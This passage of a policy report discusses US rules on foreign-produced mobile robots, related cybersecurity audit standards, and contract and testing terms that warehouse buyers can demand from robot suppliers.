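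Internal auditors must not have regular cybersecurity duties at the site and must be independent of the measures they audit, but they can work for the company they audit. The rule prevents staff from auditing their own work. It doesn't remove the company's influence over the result, which was the main problem with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The U.S. Coast Guard has required incident reports since July 2025 and staff training since January 2026. Companies have until 16 July 2027 to appoint a cybersecurity officer, complete an assessment and submit a plan. In January 2026 the Coast Guard was still finalising how it would review and approve plans, and was storing those already submitted (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), so it is too early to know whether the audits find many problems.

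The power grid standards are stricter about connections. For important systems, a company must give a reason for each kind of traffic it allows through the network boundary and block everything else. It must also be able to see when a supplier is connected remotely and end the session. A warehouse could apply both rules to its robots' support link. Adopting the full audit process would be less sensible, because collecting evidence for it can take staff away from maintenance.

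The pipeline directives require operators to list every external connection to their operational technology and to review the network's design, including its actual traffic, every two years. These requirements resemble the comparison between declared and observed links, but they apply only to pipeline companies that the government has identified as critical.

### The US restriction on foreign-produced robots

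The United States instead restricts mobile robots according to where they are produced. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "advanced robotic devices" produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it (FCC fact sheet, 2026).

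Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A robot is covered if it meets all these conditions:

- It moves on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.
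- Software on the robot or elsewhere controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands.

The warehouse robot meets every condition, whether or not its planner runs in the cloud. The definition excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, certain medical and mobility devices, and fixed industrial robots. It covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the conditions.

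The FCC's restriction on "foreign-produced" robots covers those from any foreign country, not only China. A robot is exempt if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and, in general, more than 65% of its component costs are domestic. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that this share rises to 75% in 2029 and that parts from allied countries don't count as domestic.

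Suppose a manufacturer assembles the warehouse robot in Ohio from $20,000 of components, of which $12,500 are American. The domestic share is 62.5%, so the robot counts as foreign. If the manufacturer replaces an imported $1,000 battery with an American one at the same price, the share becomes

13,500 / 20,000 = 67.5%,

and the robot counts as domestic. Its passwords, cloud service and support link haven't changed.

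Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about part of this test. Morgan Lewis points out that procurement law generally waives the component test for commercial off-the-shelf products, so American assembly might be enough for them. In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?*, Alden argues that the waiver covers only government purchases and wants the FCC to confirm this. Alden works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and supports the restriction.

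### Exemptions and updates

Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, and owners can keep using them. That includes the Unitree G1, according to Alden. The restriction doesn't affect sales to the federal government, although separate purchasing rules may. Researchers and companies can import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing and development, but the FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40.

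For other new models, the producer can apply to the Department of War for Conditional Approval by 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis lists what the application must contain:

- the company's owners, directors and any foreign government influence;
- a bill of materials with the origin of every component, and who is responsible for software updates;
- a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with investment and hiring figures.

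The list doesn't include a security test, such as an attempt to log in to the robot, though the department can ask for more information.

Under rules from 2025, adding a robot to the FCC's Covered List would have blocked even security patches for models already on sale. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029.

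That waiver doesn't cover hardware changes. If the supplier stops making the robot's lidar, the manufacturer may need special permission to fit a different one. The FCC first granted such permission for a robot in October 2026, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots.

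### Inspection or exclusion?

The government's two main reasons for the restriction are that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and that somebody could spy through the robots or, in the determination's words, "remotely commandeer" them. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the determination also cites remote access to as many as 7,000 robots in homes. That matches the number in reports about DJI's vacuums.

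Supporters argue that inspection can't find everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) that somebody could alter a single robot on the production line or in transit, so a clean sample says little about the next unit. Suppose one robot in 1,000 contains an altered chip, and an inspector takes 30 apart. The chance of finding one is

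1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%.

An inspection also can't show what a future update will do. If a foreign government can order a manufacturer to send a harmful update, even a perfect inspection of today's software offers little protection. Alden adds that storing data in the United States would reduce spying but not the risk of remote control. Alden also says that acting now is cheaper than replacing millions of robots later.

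These are good arguments for considering who controls a robot, but the restriction depends mainly on where the manufacturer builds it and what the parts cost. A foreign-owned company's robots can qualify if it builds them in the United States, while robots from an allied country need approval. A hidden $10 modem would be 0.05% of a $20,000 component bill, so it would hardly affect the 65% test. Foreign manufacturers can also keep updating robots they have already sold. Blocking those updates would leave known flaws unfixed, but allowing them preserves the route that worries the government.

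The US Commerce Department's rule for connected cars fits the concern about control better than the robot restriction does, because it applies based on links to China or Russia. Sidley notes that the rule takes effect in stages, from model year 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware. The robot restriction took effect immediately.

Critics also argue that domestic robots can be just as insecure. Matt Wyckhouse of the security company Finite State supports the restriction but wants the government to test devices as well. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* includes a comment that matches Wyckhouse's statement to ClearanceJobs: "Security is a property of engineering, not geography." The flaw in DJI's server supports this view, because an American company could make the same mistake in checking customers' permissions. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock told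 ClearanceJobs that blocking imports does nothing about similar devices already in use. Both points hold even though security companies may profit from more testing.

The restriction also has an economic purpose. China has about 85% of the humanoid market, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), and Beijing called the measure protectionist. Costs will probably rise for many American robot makers too, because they rely on Chinese components or assemble robots overseas, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*.

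Excluding a manufacturer makes the most sense where a hostile government could control it and a compromised robot could do severe damage, such as at a military base. Inspection is still necessary, because a warehouse that buys only American robots could still get one with a default password.

### What a buyer can demand

A contract can cover what these laws leave out. The operator should attach the important demands to the order:

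| Subject | What the supplier promises | How the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI features and connections | A list of every function that uses AI, where each model runs, and every link, including radios that are switched off | Traffic capture and radio scan before acceptance |
| Work without the supplier's cloud | Safe parking at once, and basic deliveries on fixed routes within a day | Cut the link during a trial |
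| Audit rights | A yearly inspection of the robot, app, support link and cloud by an inspector the operator chooses | Written permission from each company, attached to the contract |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, instructions or settings, and 90 days' access to the old version | A fixed set of tasks every day |
| Acceptance | No final payment until the robot passes the agreed tests | The inspector's report |
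| Remedies | Deadlines for fixes, price reductions for delays, and a refund if the fixes fail | A second test of each fix |

Working without the cloud matters even if nobody attacks the robot. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that buyers should ask what happens if the cloud or the vendor becomes unavailable. If the planning company goes bankrupt, the warehouse could be left with 40 parked robots. A simple on-board program that follows fixed routes would be slower, but customers would still get some of their orders.

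The notice period needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because waiting 30 days would leave a known flaw open. The supplier could send these fixes immediately and explain them the same day.

Remedies should not hurt the operator more than the supplier. Ending the contract might stop security updates for robots that the warehouse still needs, so the supplier should promise to continue updates for a fixed period afterward. Withholding money is simpler. If the 40 robots cost $50,000 each, the operator could hold back 20% of the price, or $400,000, until they pass, which gives the supplier a reason to fix them.

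### From a vague clause to a testable one

A supplier might offer this clause:

> The robot shall continue to operate safely if it loses its internet connection.

If the robot parks in front of a fire exit, the supplier could argue that it was safe because it hit nobody. A very slow connection might not count as a lost one, although it can be just as dangerous. The clause also doesn't specify who tests the robot or what happens if it fails. A better version would be:

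> An inspector chosen by the operator will interrupt the planner link in 60 trials, at random moments during normal tasks. The inspector will cut the link in 20 trials, delay every message by 10 seconds in another 20, and repeatedly cut and restore the link in the last 20. Each time, the robot will stop within 60 seconds, outside every area marked "no parking". The protective stop and the red button will work throughout. The robot will not move again until the link has been stable for 30 seconds and the robot has received a new task. If any trial fails, the supplier will correct the fault at its own cost within 30 days, and the inspector will repeat all 60 trials. If any repeat trial fails, the operator may return the robots for a full refund.

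The inspector should repeat the test after any update that changes how the robot handles a lost link.

If all 60 trials pass, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for this mix of interruptions is below about 5%. Each kind of interruption has only 20 trials, so the bound for any one kind is about 14%. An operator who worries most about slow connections should run more trials with them.

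The supplier could reasonably object that a good robot might fail by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of passing all 60 trials is only

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

The parties could instead agree on 93 trials and allow one failure. This gives nearly the same 5% bound, and the robot with a 1% failure rate would now pass about 76% of the time. The extra 33 trials would take the inspector perhaps half a day. The parties should not allow any failure of the red button, because people rely on it when everything else has failed.

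### Cost and small buyers

Suppose an inspection costs $30,000 (20 days at $1,500 a day). That is 1.5% of the price for a warehouse that buys 40 robots for $2 million, but 60% for a shop that buys one robot for $50,000, so the shop will probably skip the inspection.

Small buyers can split the cost of much of this work. If 17 of the 20 days go to the app, cloud service and robot software, which are the same for everyone, 40 buyers would each pay about $640 for that part. The other three days cover each site's aisles, accounts and settings, and cost another $4,500. Each buyer would still pay about 10% of the robot's price in total, but could reduce that by having a trained employee do some of the site checks with a written procedure.

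Each buyer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for an inspection, since the results help everyone. A trade body or insurer could instead collect a small fee from all its members and commission one inspection per model. It could also negotiate a standard contract, because a manufacturer may not want to lose several hundred shops as customers, even if it would ignore a request from one.

Under the EU's Data Act, an unfair contract term about data isn't binding if one company imposes it on another. That could help a small shop whose supplier denies it access to records from the shop's robot, but it doesn't give the shop a right to inspect the supplier's cloud.

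A small buyer that can't negotiate should compare what suppliers already offer. It can ask for the latest inspection summary, a list of connections and a way to switch off remote support. A well-organised manufacturer can provide these at little cost. Renting by the month gives the buyer more influence than buying, because a renter can return the robot if the supplier ignores a serious flaw.
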